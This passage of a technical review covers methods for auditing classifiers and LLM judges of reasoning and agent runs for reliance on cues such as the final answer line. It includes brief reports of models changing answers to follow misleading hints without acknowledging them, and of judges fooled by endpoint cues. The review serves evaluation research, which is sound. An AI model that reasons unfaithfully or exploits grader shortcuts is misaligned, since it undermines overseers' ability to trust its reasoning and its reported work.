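Two of the tests have the same McNemar statistic, 1.6, but only the one with 400 inputs supports equivalence. *NOLLI* (2026) reports a real case similar to the test with 4,000 inputs. It compared models on English and Korean versions of the same puzzles. McNemar's test found a difference for four models, but no difference exceeded 4.8 points, which is within the equivalence margin of 10.

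With only 10 disagreements, the choice of test matters as well. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, favour a "mid-p" test over the exact test, which they consider too conservative. The mid-p test counts only half the probability of the observed split. For a 7 to 3 split, the exact p-value is 0.34 and the mid-p value is 0.23.

A test for equivalence needs a margin chosen before anyone sees the data. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) derives its margins from the data, so it describes them as ruling out larger effects, not as establishing equivalence. Kaplan reports such a bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval. In some cases this range was wider than 5 points, and for those Kaplan says only that the test detected nothing.

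An equivalence result also applies only to the settings tested. One of Kaplan's models was trained on mostly harmful medical advice and then asked questions about self-interest. When it reasoned before answering, it was within 3 points of its comparison model. With reasoning switched off, it gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the comparison model.

Auditors can work out in advance how many inputs they need. A test has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 2.8 standard errors, which is about 5.4 points in the worked example. If the two edits give different results on a share q of inputs, detecting an excess of δ takes roughly

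n = 7.84 × q / δ²

independent inputs. In the worked example q is 16%, so detecting 5 points takes about 500 inputs and detecting 2 points takes about 3,100.

Suppose the cue edit flips none of the 400 labels. The standard error formula then gives zero, which understates the uncertainty. It is better to find the true flip rates that would make zero flips unlikely. If the true rate is r, the chance of no flips is (1 − r)⁴⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when r is about 0.75%. The "rule of three" approximates this upper limit as 3/n, where n is the number of labels tested. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule for drug trials in which no patient suffers a suspected side effect. A grader that passes this test could still change its verdict on about 7,500 of a million traces. If the 400 traces came from 100 problems and traces of the same problem always behaved alike, n would be 100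 and the limit would be 3%.

### Consistency scores depend on accuracy

Auditors who edit each input in several ways often report the share of inputs that a classifier gets right in every version. This measures accuracy as well as invariance. If a classifier is right with probability p on each of k versions, and its errors are independent, it is right on all of them with probability pᵏ. With six versions, this probability is 80% for a classifier with 96.4% accuracy and 40% for one with 86%, even if neither responds to the edits.

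In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine language models whether 50 mathematical statements were true, using the original wording and several rewordings of each. DeepSeek V3 was right 96.4% of the time and got every version right for 82% of the theorems. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right 86.0% of the time and got every version right for only 50%. Thomas and Thomas then randomly shuffled each model's right and wrong answers across all the items to see what accuracy alone would produce. Shuffling preserves a model's accuracy but breaks any link between versions of the same theorem. In the shuffled data, the share of theorems with every version right had a spread of 40.3 points between the models, compared with 32 points in the real data. The real spread was smaller because a model that failed one version of a theorem tended to fail others.

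Thomas and Thomas then restricted the comparison to the 43 theorems that every model judged correctly in the original wording, and left out rewordings that an audit had flagged as faulty. At least one rewording still flipped DeepSeek V3's answer on 4.7% of these theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5's on 41.9%. This is much better evidence of sensitivity to wording, because all the models started with correct answers on the same theorems.

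The restriction removes only part of the compounding problem, though they argue that it removes all of it. A theorem counts as flipped if any rewording flips it, so the rate rises with the number of rewordings. With six independent rewordings, 41.9% of theorems would correspond to a flip rate of about 9% per rewording, and 4.7% to about 1%. The gap between the models is still large, but a flip rate of 42% of theorems doesn't mean that 42% of answers flipped.

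Selecting items that a model got right also creates a bias, because some of those answers were lucky and would be wrong on a second run even without an edit. Thomas and Thomas checked this by sampling each answer eight times. For Claude Haiku 4.5, at least one rewording flipped the verdict on 37.5% of the theorems it had judged correctly, and 35.4% flipped consistently, so chance accounted for about 2 percentage points. The models between the two extremes were too close to rank with 50 theorems.

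An auditor comparing graders of reasoning can apply the same restriction by keeping only the traces that every grader judged correctly before the edit. The auditor needs to select traces for the sham edits in the same way, so that verdicts that were correct by chance affect both flip rates equally.

### The scoring instrument

All of these measures assume that the auditor knows which label the classifier chose. This is easy to tell when the classifier returns "valid" or "faulty". When it returns free text, the auditor needs a second classifier to interpret the text, and the result then depends on both classifiers.

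In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Young (2026) applied three such classifiers to the same 10,276 traces. In each trace, a model had changed its answer to match a misleading hint, and each classifier labeled whether the written reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Classifier | Traces that acknowledge the hint |
|---|---|
| 38 text patterns, such as "the professor suggested" | 74.4% |
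| The same patterns, then a vote of three language models on the rest | 82.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, asked whether the hint was a reason for the answer | 69.7% |

The difference comes mostly from how the classifiers define what they measure. Suppose a model writes that a professor suggested B, analyses the question and says that its analysis also leads to B. The patterns detect the mention of the hint, but Claude Sonnet 4 tends to treat it as incidental because the text presents the analysis as the reason for the answer. Young had no human labels and doesn't claim that any of the classifiers is correct.

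For sycophancy hints, which appeal to someone's opinion, the combined method and Claude Sonnet 4 agreed on 56.5% of the traces, compared with the 53.7% expected by chance from their overall rates. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.06. In 883 traces only the combined method found an acknowledgement, and in 2 only Claude Sonnet 4 did. The choice of classifier also changed how the models ranked, with Qwen3.5-27B first of twelve under the combined method and seventh under Claude Sonnet 4.

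Comparing scores before and after a change offers some protection against a scorer's biases, which Kaplan argues cancel out if they are the same both times. But Young's results show that the bias can depend on the kind of text. The acknowledgement rate is higher for sycophancy hints than for hints about the grader when measured with the combined method (97.3% versus 80.6%), but lower when measured with Claude Sonnet 4 (53.9% versus 77.7%). An auditor whose edit turned one kind of text into the other could therefore get opposite results from the two methods.

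## How a badly built edit misleads the auditor

In an invariance test, the auditor attributes any change in output to the cue, which is justified only if the edit changed nothing else that affects the output. A faulty edit can cause a false alarm, where a classifier that ignores the cue appears to rely on it, or a false pass, where a classifier that relies on the cue appears to ignore it. Most faults cause mainly one of these errors, so an auditor who knows what went wrong with an edit often knows which results to distrust.

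### Edits that change the correct label

If an edit alters the content, the correct label may change too. When it does, a good classifier changes its output, and the auditor records a false alarm. This skews comparisons against classifiers that rely on the content. Ravuru and Srivastava checked 100 edits by hand and found that 6 failed to preserve the label. On those 100 edits, a perfect classifier would have a flip rate of 6%, while one that always gives the same output would have a flip rate of 0%.

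Sensitivity tests have the reverse problem. If an edit that should invalidate a step leaves it valid, a good grader keeps its verdict, and the auditor wrongly calls the grader insensitive. For some edits, such as shuffling the steps of a solution, people disagree about the correct label.

The best remedy is to build the examples so that the label cannot change. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, did this with Waterbirds, a collection of bird photographs cut out and pasted onto scenes of land or water. The task is to tell landbirds from waterbirds, and 95% of the training images of each kind have the matching background. Each image has the form

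x = A·F + (1 − A)·B,

where F is the bird, B is the background and A is a mask that equals 1 on the bird and 0 elsewhere. Wang and Lu replaced B with a scene of the opposite kind and left F and A alone, so the bird stayed the same.

Something similar is possible for reasoning if a program can check the content. *Decodable but Not Faithful* (Ananthula and Kumarappan, 2026) changed one line of a proof and used Lean, a language whose software checks mathematical proofs, to label the result, so no person had to judge whether the proof was valid. For the theorem a + b = b + a, Lean accepts a proof that cites the commutativity of addition and rejects one that cites the commutativity of multiplication.

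Ordinary worked solutions are harder to check by machine, because a calculator can confirm that each equation is true but not that it was the right one to use. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) found no false equation in 67.1% of the wrong solutions that LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small language model, wrote for school mathematics problems.

When nothing can guarantee the label, people have to check it. Wang and Lu inspected 100 random pairs for each dataset and editing method. They looked for damaged objects, visible seams and remains of the cue, and revised the method if more than 5% of pairs failed. They did this before the main analysis, so the results could not influence which edits they rejected. But a method with five failures in 100 would pass, even though its true failure rate could be about 10%.

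In a stricter, blind check, the checkers label a shuffled mix of originals, cue edits and sham edits without knowing which is which, what the auditor expects or what the classifier's outputs were. If their labels change more often after cue edits than after sham edits, the cue edits are probably altering the content.

### Unnatural inputs

The simplest way to remove a cue is to delete or cover it, but this often produces an input unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a black rectangle or a solution that breaks off mid-sentence. The classifier may respond to this damage rather than to the loss of the cue, leading the auditor to conclude wrongly that it relied on the cue.

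Researchers who study explanations of neural networks met this problem early, when they tested whether a method had found the important pixels by deleting those pixels and measuring the loss of accuracy. In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Sara Hooker and colleagues pointed out that accuracy might fall only because the network had never seen such damaged images. They therefore deleted the pixels from the training images too, and retrained. The damaged images are then no longer unfamiliar, but the measured accuracy is that of a new network, which may have learned to use a different cue.

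Deletion can also cause a false pass. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (2018), Shi Feng and colleagues removed input words one at a time, always choosing the word that seemed to matter least to the model. Models often kept their original prediction with high confidence even when only a word or two remained and people could not make sense of the input. An auditor who saw the prediction stay the same after each deletion might conclude that none of the deleted words mattered.

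Replacing a cue is usually better than deleting it. Wang and Lu used real scenes because black or blurred backgrounds would have produced a kind of image absent from the classifier's training data. They used plain backgrounds only for a secondary check.

When an edit changes the final answer, some oddness is hard to avoid, because a wrong answer after valid steps contradicts them. Traces with a faulty step can separate the effect of the answer from that of the contradiction. Suppose a faulty step leads to 12 when the correct answer is 14. Changing the last line to 14 makes the answer right but contradicts the steps. A grader that relies on right answers will raise its score, while one that responds to contradictions will lower it.

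### The answer line in tests that corrupt reasoning

An edit can also change a second feature besides the one the auditor intends to change. The best-documented case for endpoint features involves corruption studies, a kind of sensitivity test. Researchers introduce errors into some steps of a chain of reasoning, give it to a language model along with the question, and measure how often the model still answers correctly. If accuracy falls, they infer that the model was using those steps.

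In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Gabriel Garcia argues that such tests often detect where the answer is written. The main experiment used GSM8K problems, whose solutions end with a line such as "The answer is 24". Garcia divided each solution into thirds and corrupted one third at a time by swapping arithmetic operators, adding one to numbers and exchanging words such as "plus" and "minus". Corrupting the last third therefore damaged the answer line as well as the reasoning. Garcia then repeated the test with the answer line removed and the reasoning left in place. The figures below show how often the model Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly.

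| Solutions | Intact | First third corrupted | Middle third corrupted | Last third corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the answer line (100 problems) | 97.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% | 21.0% |
| Without it (300 problems) | 96.0% | 94.3% | 89.7% | 92.0% |

With the answer line, only the last steps appear to matter, since corrupting them lowers accuracy by 76 percentage points. Without it, the same corruption lowers accuracy by 4 points, and the middle steps matter most. The question alone was enough for only 6% of right answers, so the model did need the solution.

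The 19-fold reduction is less precise than it looks. Garcia reports the 76-point drop for 100 problems in some places and for a matched set of 300 in others. The p-value of 0.022 quoted beside the ratio is only for a test of whether the remaining 4-point drop differs from zero. That drop comes from 18 problems that got worse and 6 that got better, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.8 to 7.2 points. Even if the 76 were exact, the reduction could be from about 11-fold to 90-fold. The 72-point difference between the two drops is a more stable summary.

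Results for larger models are mixed. Removing the answer line cut the 7-billion-parameter version's accuracy on intact solutions from 60.6% to 27.3%, so Garcia compared only the 76 of 300 problems that it solved in both formats. On these, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by 97.4 points with the answer line and by 10.5 without it. For the 14-billion version, tested on 100 problems, the drops were 17 points and 2 points. The 32-billion version solved all 100 problems without the answer line, and corrupting the last third made no difference. Garcia did not test frontier models, so the effect may be much weaker or absent in them. The experiments also used only one type of corruption, and nearly all the solutions had a fixed closing line.

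Garcia's other experiments support the explanation. One paired correct or corrupted reasoning steps with a right or wrong answer line, using 300 problems for each combination. Qwen 2.5-3B answered correctly 95% of the time with corrupted steps and a right answer line, but only 40% of the time with correct steps and a wrong one. Another experiment showed that the position of a wrong answer also mattered. The 7B version repeated the answer 59% of the time when it came at the end of the reasoning, but 2% when it came in a header before the question.

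The models in these experiments solved problems rather than grading steps, but the same flaw would affect a test of a grader. If an auditor corrupts the last third of each solution, including the answer line, a grader that reads only that line would still lower its score and pass the sensitivity test.

Garcia recommends that corruption studies confirm that the model needs the reasoning at all, record where the answer appears, and corrupt every part of the chain separately. Repeating the test without the answer line shows whether the result depends on that line.

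### What else an evidence swap changes

Swapping whole passages changes even more text. Ananthula and Kumarappan tested a language model on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, by keeping the claim fixed and replacing the evidence with evidence that had a different label. They trained probes to predict the label from the model's internal activations over either the evidence or the claim.

In a pretrained GPT-2, the evidence probe predicted the new label in about 46% of swaps and the old one in about 23%. Ananthula and Kumarappan interpret this as genuine sensitivity to the evidence. But GPT-2 processes text from left to right, and they describe placing the evidence before the claim. If so, the activations over the evidence contain no information about the claim, and the probe cannot be comparing the two. It can beat guessing only because the evidence passages themselves contain clues to the label,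 perhaps in their topic, length or wording, and the swap changed those features too.

In a small model trained from scratch, the claim probe was right 98.4% of the time and followed the new label in 96.0% of swaps. Ananthula and Kumarappan suggest that it exploited the claim's wording, but that wording stayed the same in every swap, so the new label must have reached the probe some other way. The model could have carried information forward from the evidence, or some other text might have changed with the evidence, such as the written label that ends each example. The high accuracy makes a leak plausible, since the much stronger BERT reached only 86.2% in Schuster and colleagues' tests on ordinary FEVER pairs.

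The remedy is the crossed design that Schuster and colleagues used, in which a probe that sees only the evidence cannot beat chance.

Even the one-line Lean edits probably changed more than one line. Each example also included a short informal explanation, drawn from stock phrases for valid proofs or for particular kinds of error. When Ananthula and Kumarappan gave a proof the wrong explanation, a probe on the explanation matched the proof's label only 1% of the time. But the same probe's prediction changed correctly on every one-line pair, so the explanations in those pairs must have changed along with the proofs.

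### Artefacts of the editor

An editor can also add a new feature. In some versions of the answer-line experiment, Garcia replaced the line with the filler "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Phi-3-mini then put a minus sign on 58 of 100 answers, and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 94 of 100. Corrupting the last third of the solution improved the Qwen model's accuracy from 6% to 16%, apparently because it disrupted the filler's effect. With a different filler, "The calculation above gives the result", Phi-3-mini's accuracy on intact solutions rose from 41% to 90%. An auditor who had tried only the first filler could have drawn badly wrong conclusions about the answer line.

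When a language model makes the edit, the unintended changes are subtler. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o to change only the sentiment of a text, and it nearly always corrected typing errors as well. Suppose a grader ignores the stated answer but adds 0.3 for correct spelling. If the model changes the answer and also fixes the spelling, the score rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and the auditor wrongly concludes that the grader relies on the answer. The auditor can also wrongly pass a grader that does rely on the answer, because if the new answer lowers the score by 0.3 and the corrected spelling raises it by 0.3, the score doesn't change.

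Reber and colleagues solve this by rewriting twice. The first rewrite changes the feature under test, and the second changes it back. They then compare the two rewrites and leave out the original. In the example, both rewrites are tidy and score 0.8, so the measured effect of the answer is correctly zero.

They proved that this gives an unbiased estimate of the average effect under two conditions. The side effects of rewriting must have the same distribution in both directions, and the reward model must add their contribution to the score without interaction with the other features. The first condition fails if each rewrite lengthens the text, because the second rewrite will then be longer than the first. The second fails if a grader penalises typing errors more heavily when the answer is wrong.

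The original can also be compared with the second rewrite. The feature under test is back at its original value, so any change in score comes from the rewriting. Reber and colleagues found such a shift in the scores of a reward model called ArmoRM. People can confirm by eye that the sentiment changed, but they easily miss side effects such as small changes in grammar or tone.

### Sham edits and control regions

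The doubly rewritten text is one kind of sham edit, which puts an example through the same editing process but leaves the cue unchanged. If the cue is a stated answer, a sham edit could change "The answer is 14" to "The result is 14". If the cue edit has a much larger effect than the sham edit, the editing process cannot fully explain that effect.

Wang and Lu used sham edits to study how a visual cue's influence spreads through an image classifier. They ran the classifier on an original image and on a copy without the cue. At one layer, they replaced the first run's activations at the cue's location with those from the second, then measured how far the prediction moved towards the copy's prediction. Near the input, this replacement usually reversed the cue's effect. Deeper in the network, it stopped reversing the effect in 86% to 93% of the image pairs, typically a little over halfway through.

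The pattern might have been a side effect of editing images or overwriting activations, so Wang and Lu ran three controls.

- **Sham edit:** They replaced the background with another of the same kind, such as water with water, and inserted activations from that copy.
- **Neighbouring region:** They overwrote an area of equal size just outside the cue.
- **Random regions:** They overwrote five random areas of equal size away from the cue and averaged the results.

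The sham and random controls did not reproduce the pattern. Neighbouring regions had an intermediate effect, which makes sense because each part of a network's internal representation also draws on nearby parts of the image. Wang and Lu describe these outcomes and plot example curves but don't report average effects for the controls.

The sham edit tests whether the editing process itself affects the classifier's output, the random regions test whether overwriting any area of that size would have the same effect, and the neighbouring region tests whether the exact location matters. An auditor of text can use similar controls by changing a few words in the line above the answer and a few words elsewhere in the solution.

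A region control needs an equal-sized region that doesn't overlap the cue, which can exist only if the cue covers no more than half of the image. A background usually covers more than half, so for most backgrounds the sham edit is the only one of the three controls available. Sham edits can also fail to isolate the cue. Replacing one lake with another keeps the blue colour, while replacing a lake with a forest changes it, so comparing the two edits cannot show whether the classifier relies on the water or on its colour.

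Repeating the test with a second editing method also helps. Wang and Lu chose new backgrounds either from the opposite kind or at random from all backgrounds. Across 2,312 images, the depth at which overwriting stopped working correlated at 0.79 between the two methods, and the median difference was 11% of the network's depth. The choice of background affected individual measurements but not the general pattern.

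An auditor can also run the whole test on classifiers whose behaviour is already known. One is a grader that receives every solution with its closing line cut off, so any flips come from changes the editor made elsewhere. The other is a rule that checks only the answer. Its verdict should flip whenever the edit turns a right answer into a wrong one, so any failure to flip means the edit didn't work.

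### Surviving copies of the cue

If the same information appears in two places and the auditor removes it from only one, the classifier can still use the other, which leads to a false pass. For example, if a solution ends with "6 + 8 = 14. The answer is 14", editing only the second sentence leaves the answer visible in the first.

UrbanCars, the other main dataset that Wang and Lu used, has two cues by design. The task is to distinguish city cars from country cars. In training, the background and a second object each match the car's class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Suppose a classifier ignores the car and combines the two cues as well as possible. The figures in the table follow from these rates and equal numbers of each class.

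| Background | Second object | Probability of the class that both cues first pointed to |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 99.7% |
| Removed | Original | 95% |
| Reversed | Original | 50% |
| Reversed | Reversed | 0.3% |

Removing the background barely affects this classifier, even though it relies only on cues. Reversing the background leaves it tied between labels, and only reversing both cues reliably flips its label. Wang and Lu tested the two cues separately, and also built copies that both changed the background and removed the second object.

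Their main finding is that a similar problem occurs inside the network. Once a cue's influence has spread through the internal representation, overwriting its original location no longer removes it. Overwriting a larger area delayed this but did not prevent it. An auditor who edits activations deep in a network could therefore see no change and wrongly conclude that the cue had no effect. Editing the input and rerunning the whole network avoids this problem.

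An auditor can check for surviving copies of the cue by training a simple predictor to recover the cue's original value from the edited examples. If the predictor succeeds, the edit was incomplete.

### Cases that resist editing

Auditors can test only the examples they manage to edit, and those may not be typical. Hegde's study shows how much this can leave out. To check a model's solutions without knowing the correct answers, Hegde used a program that turned each solution into a formula and changed one number in the question. The program then computed the formula's answer to the new question and asked the model the same question. If the two answers matched, this supported the original solution.

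In one example, a solution about selling eggs at $2 each arrived at $82. With the price changed to $5, the formula predicted $205, but the model answered $450, so the test counted against the solution. (The original answer was indeed wrong.)

An edit had to meet five conditions:

- At least one solution under test used the number.
- The number appeared only once in the question.
- The new value differed from every other number in the question.
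- The new question still made sense, without fractions of a person or negative amounts.
- The change altered the prediction of at least one solution.

These rules are sensible, but only 937 of the 1,319 questions had an edit that met them all, so the other 29% went untested. Another 90 questions dropped out of the main analysis because the program could not parse the model's first answer, which left 847.

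The remaining questions were easier than average. The model had solved 31.6% of them, compared with 27.8% of the full set. Hegde's counts imply that it had solved only 21.0% of the 472 that dropped out. Failed solutions that never engage with the question were missing altogether, because they use none of its numbers and so no edit could meet the first condition. The test's performance on the remaining solutions therefore doesn't show how well it would work on failures of this kind.

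Selective coverage can bias a result in either direction. A false pass is likely if the classifier relies on the cue mainly in messy or difficult cases, which are also the hardest to edit. If an auditor can edit a share p of the examples and finds a flip rate of f among them, the rate for the full set lies between pf and pf + (1 − p). With 71% coverage and no flips, the true rate could be as high as 29%. Editing a sample of the difficult examples by hand can narrow this range considerably.

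Coverage bias can also come from filtering on the classifier's response. Wang and Lu kept only image pairs in which removing the cue lowered the score of the classifier's original choice by at least 0.5. This filter suits their question of how a cue's influence spreads once it exists. But their 86% to 93% figure covers only cases where the cue already mattered, so it doesn't measure how often classifiers rely on backgrounds.

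### Classifiers that ignore too much

The last fault arises when developers train a classifier until it passes the test. The classifier may then stop responding to changes that matter, and invariance tests alone will not detect this, just as they do not detect a constant classifier.

Research on image classifiers established the problem well before anyone applied it to graders of reasoning. Most early work on adversarial examples concerned excessive sensitivity, where a tiny, meaningless change to an image changes the predicted label. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues showed that the same networks can also be too insensitive. The researchers could change the class-specific content of almost any image without changing the network's hidden activations. They blamed the standard training objective, which trains a network to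 find enough evidence to classify the training images but does not encourage it to use the remaining evidence.

Two years later, in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Florian Tramèr and colleagues showed that correcting one problem can worsen the other. They examined classifiers trained, and in some cases mathematically certified, to keep the same label after any small change. Some small changes lead human judges to put an image in a different class, but the classifiers kept the old label, as their training required.

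A grader of reasoning could go wrong in the same way. Suppose developers train it to give the same verdict whenever up to five words near the end of a solution change. Changing "4 × 3 = 12" to "4 × 3 = 13" is a smaller edit, so the grader may learn to ignore that error. A sensitivity test that replaces whole paragraphs would miss the problem. The sensitivity edits therefore need to be at least as small as the invariance edits and in the same part of the text, like the one-line changes to Lean proofs. Developers also need to repeat both tests after every round of training.

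### A checklist in order of use

| When | Check | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Before editing | List everything the edit will touch, and every other place where the cue's value appears | Blaming the wrong feature; surviving copies |
| Before editing | Choose natural replacement values, and fix the label by construction where possible | False alarms from strange inputs or changed labels |
| After editing | Have people label a blind mix of originals, cue edits and sham edits | Changed labels |
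| After editing | Train a simple predictor to recover the cue's old value from the edited copies | False passes from surviving copies |
| After editing | Count the examples that could not be edited and compare them with the rest | Conclusions that hold only for easy cases |
| During the test | Run sham edits and, for small cues, neighbouring and random regions | False alarms from the editing itself |
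| During the test | Include one classifier that cannot use the cue and one that uses nothing else | Errors in either direction |
| During the test | Add sensitivity edits as small as the invariance edits | Passing a classifier that ignores content |
| After the test | Repeat it with a second editor or another kind of replacement | Results that depend on one editing method |
| After any retraining | Repeat both the invariance and the sensitivity tests | Excessive invariance |

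## Testing judges of reasoning and agent runs for reliance on the ending

The ALFAgent runs from the first section contain an almost perfect endpoint cue. Each run has 30 steps, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stops at the planted error. To find out whether judges rely on such cues, Xu and Gao restricted the input, moved the cue, measured accuracy where the cue fails, and checked whether rankings depended on the mix of failures or the choice of metric.

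### Where an agent's reasoning stops

Xu and Gao found a second cue by restricting the input to a simple classifier, which they trained on the words of individual steps. It scored each step without seeing the task or the rest of the run, then picked the highest-scoring one. The classifier found the error in all 311 runs, and in 95.2% of 3,276 runs by another agent, smolagents, whose reasoning almost always continues to the final step. Without the reasoning text, its accuracy on ALFAgent fell to 21.2%.

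This second cue may not be spurious. In one run, the agent has to put a cellphone in a desk but decides to use a CD, arguing that a cellphone is "functionally the same kind of small handheld media device". A careful reader could spot that mistake from the step alone. In another run, the agent sets off to put down a book that it describes as "accounted for", but it never found the book. A reader would need the earlier steps to spot this mistake. The classifier catches both errors. Xu and Gao acknowledge that it could be detecting mistakes that are evident in the text, or traces of how the benchmark's builders inserted them.

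To test for reliance on where the reasoning stops, Xu and Gao left the error in place and extended the reasoning to step 30. One version put the same generic sentence in every empty reasoning field after the error: "The trajectory continues with the information available at this step." In another, the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a plausible reason for each of the agent's later actions, 6,540 sentences in total. The model was not told which step was the error. A program checked that the sentences contained no words such as "wrong" or "loop", and human reviewers passed 71 of a sample of 72.

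Some of the judges were zero-shot, meaning they had no training on the benchmark. Others were small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, that Xu and Gao fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels, twice each with different random seeds. The table gives the percentage of errors that each judge found, with the results for both fine-tuned versions of a model in the same cell.

| Version of the runs | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Fine-tuned 1.5B | Fine-tuned 8B |
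|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 58.8 | 57.2 | 100.0, 99.7 | 99.7, 99.7 |
| All reasoning removed | 15.1 | 15.1 | 8.4, 8.4 | 8.7, 15.8 |
| Generic sentence after the error | 61.1 | 54.7 | 70.4, 40.5 | 86.5, 98.4 |
| Task-related reasoning after the error | 54.7 | 48.2 | 2.3, 0.6 | 64.0, 68.8 |

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 clearly use the reasoning, since removing it lowered their accuracy by more than 40 percentage points, but there is little sign that they use the place where it stops. Adding task-related text moved none of their 361 correct answers to step 30 and lowered their accuracy by only 4.2 and 9.0 points. The step-by-step classifier, the audit's baseline for distraction, also lost 9.0 points. That figure is only a rough allowance for distraction, because the zero-shot judges' new mistakes overlapped with the classifier's only slightly more than chance would predict.

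The fine-tuned judges lost far more. With the task-related text, Qwen3-8B lost only 4.5 points before fine-tuning, but 35.7 and 30.9 points afterwards. Training on the benchmark's labels therefore created most of the weakness.

These judges depend on the cue without following it under the strict definition, but many of their answers landed very close to step 30. In the two versions of the 1.5B model, 216 and 175 answers moved to step 29. Counting answers within one step of the new ending raises the cue-following rate from 8% and 0% to about 78% and 57%. The planted errors are almost never that late in a run, so a default to common error positions doesn't explain these answers. The 8B model's wrong answers were more spread out, with a median at step 25. An auditor who moves a cue along a sequence should report how far the answers moved and how many reached the exact target.

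The generic sentence lowered the 8B model's scores by 13.2 and 1.3 points, much less than the task-related text did. The model had probably learned to use the point where the agent's substantive reasoning ends as a cue, since both edits should have affected it equally if it relied only on empty reasoning fields. Filling the later steps with a generic sentence leaves that point at the error, so much of the cue remains. All of the 8B model's answers that became wrong in this version moved to the step right after the error, where the generic sentence first appears.

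Xu and Gao also ran a sham edit on one fine-tuned version of each model, adding the generic sentence to every step before the error. The reasoning still stopped at the error and accuracy didn't fall, so the losses came from the sentence's position rather than the sentence itself. They ran no equivalent control for the task-related text, which caused the largest losses.

Another control tested the wording by having DeepSeek V4 Pro paraphrase the reasoning at the error step and, separately, at the step before it. Neither edit changed the accuracy of GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 or the fine-tuned judges by as much as 2 points. This is good evidence that the judges don't depend on exact phrasing, but weaker evidence about the wording cue as a whole, because the step-by-step classifier still found 273 of 285 errors after paraphrasing.

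ALFAgent has almost no conflict examples, so the two remaining tests were more useful on other data. The AFTraj benchmark combines planted errors with failures that agents produced on their own. GPT-4.1 and a classifier that reads one turn at a time each found 82 of its 163 errors, but they had only 36 in common. The classifier found 65.7% of the planted errors and 20.0% of the natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. They tied only because two thirds of the errors were planted. GPT-4.1 is the better choice for debugging real failures, although the subject matter may explain part of the difference, since every coding failure in the test was planted.

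On a third benchmark, Aegis, the task is to name the faulty agents in a conversation. A rule that blames every agent scored 49.2% on a metric that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. But when only the exact set of faulty agents counted, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Right answers after bad reasoning

The most obvious endpoint cue in a worked solution is the stated answer. Sun and colleagues built a dataset of 1,001 conflict examples by adding one of four flaws to sound solutions to school and competition problems while keeping the right answer. The table shows how often three open-weight models rejected the flawed solutions.

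| Flaw | How the team introduced it | GPT-oss-20B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circular reasoning | A language model rewrote the solution to assert its answer without deriving it | 93.7% | 88.3% | 100.0% |
| Missing premise | They deleted a fact from the question that the solution uses | 68.2% | 63.0% | 73.2% |
| Shuffled steps | They put the steps in random order | 22.8% | 17.2% | 50.0% |
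| Missing step | They deleted an essential step | 41.1% | 13.7% | 37.5% |

In the main experiment, nine reasoning models marked solutions from 0 to 3, and any score below 3 counted as detecting a flaw. Accuracy on the flawed solutions ranged from 25.2% for o1 to 83.4% for Claude Fable 5. The models mostly recognised circular reasoning, but many struggled with shuffled steps and all did poorly on missing steps.

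Two control sets show that the models could grade solutions when the reasoning and the answer were both right or both wrong. One contained 861 original solutions with sound steps and right answers, and every model gave full marks to at least 90.5% of them. The other contained 861 solutions with faulty reasoning and wrong answers, written by the language model Gemini 3 Flash, and every model rejected at least 97.4% of them.

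The models might have recognised Gemini's style instead of its mistakes, so Sun and colleagues generated 240 more wrong solutions in the style of the originals. Five models rejected between 88.8% and 99.6% of these. Most results barely changed, but Claude Opus 4.7 gave full marks to 11.3% of the new solutions, up from 2.6% of the old ones, which suggests style had helped it a little.

The control sets don't isolate the effect of the answer, because the kind of flaw changes too. Gemini's wrong solutions contain arithmetic mistakes, wrong formulas and misread questions, while the solutions with right answers have shuffled or missing steps. Models could do worse on the second group even if the answer had no effect on their judgments.

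The patching experiment comes closer to isolating it. Sun and colleagues took flawed solutions that a model had accepted and changed only the answer.

1. They made a copy of each solution with its answer N replaced by N + 1, and ran the model on the copy.
2. They saved the model's internal activations at the position of the wrong answer.
3. They ran the model on the original solution but overwrote the activations at the answer's position with the saved ones.
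4. They let the model finish grading and recorded whether its verdict changed from "correct" to "incorrect".

The model therefore received the same flawed steps in both cases, but processed the answer as if it were wrong. Overwriting every layer flipped 52% to 86% of verdicts across four models, while overwriting a single layer flipped 14% to 47%. Changing the answer in the text flipped 51% to 87%, about as many as overwriting every layer, so the edit's effect passes mainly through the model's representation of the answer.

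All of these solutions were flawed before and after the edit, so the correct verdict was always "incorrect" and every flip means the earlier verdict was wrong. The flips show that the verdicts depend on the answer. Sun and colleagues go further and attribute the mistakes to "answer confirmation bias", in which a model finds that the answer is right and then overlooks or excuses bad steps.

However, changing the answer also adds a new error for the model to detect. In one of their examples, a solution full of empty jargon ends with an algebraic expression whose first coefficient is 21. When the patch changed this to 22, GPT-oss-20B rejected the solution because the coefficient was wrong and did not mention the jargon. A grader that had missed the original flaw for a reason unrelated to the answer would also reject the changed solution. A tester could distinguish these explanations by counting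 how many of the new rejections mention the original flaw, or by deleting the answer instead of making it wrong.

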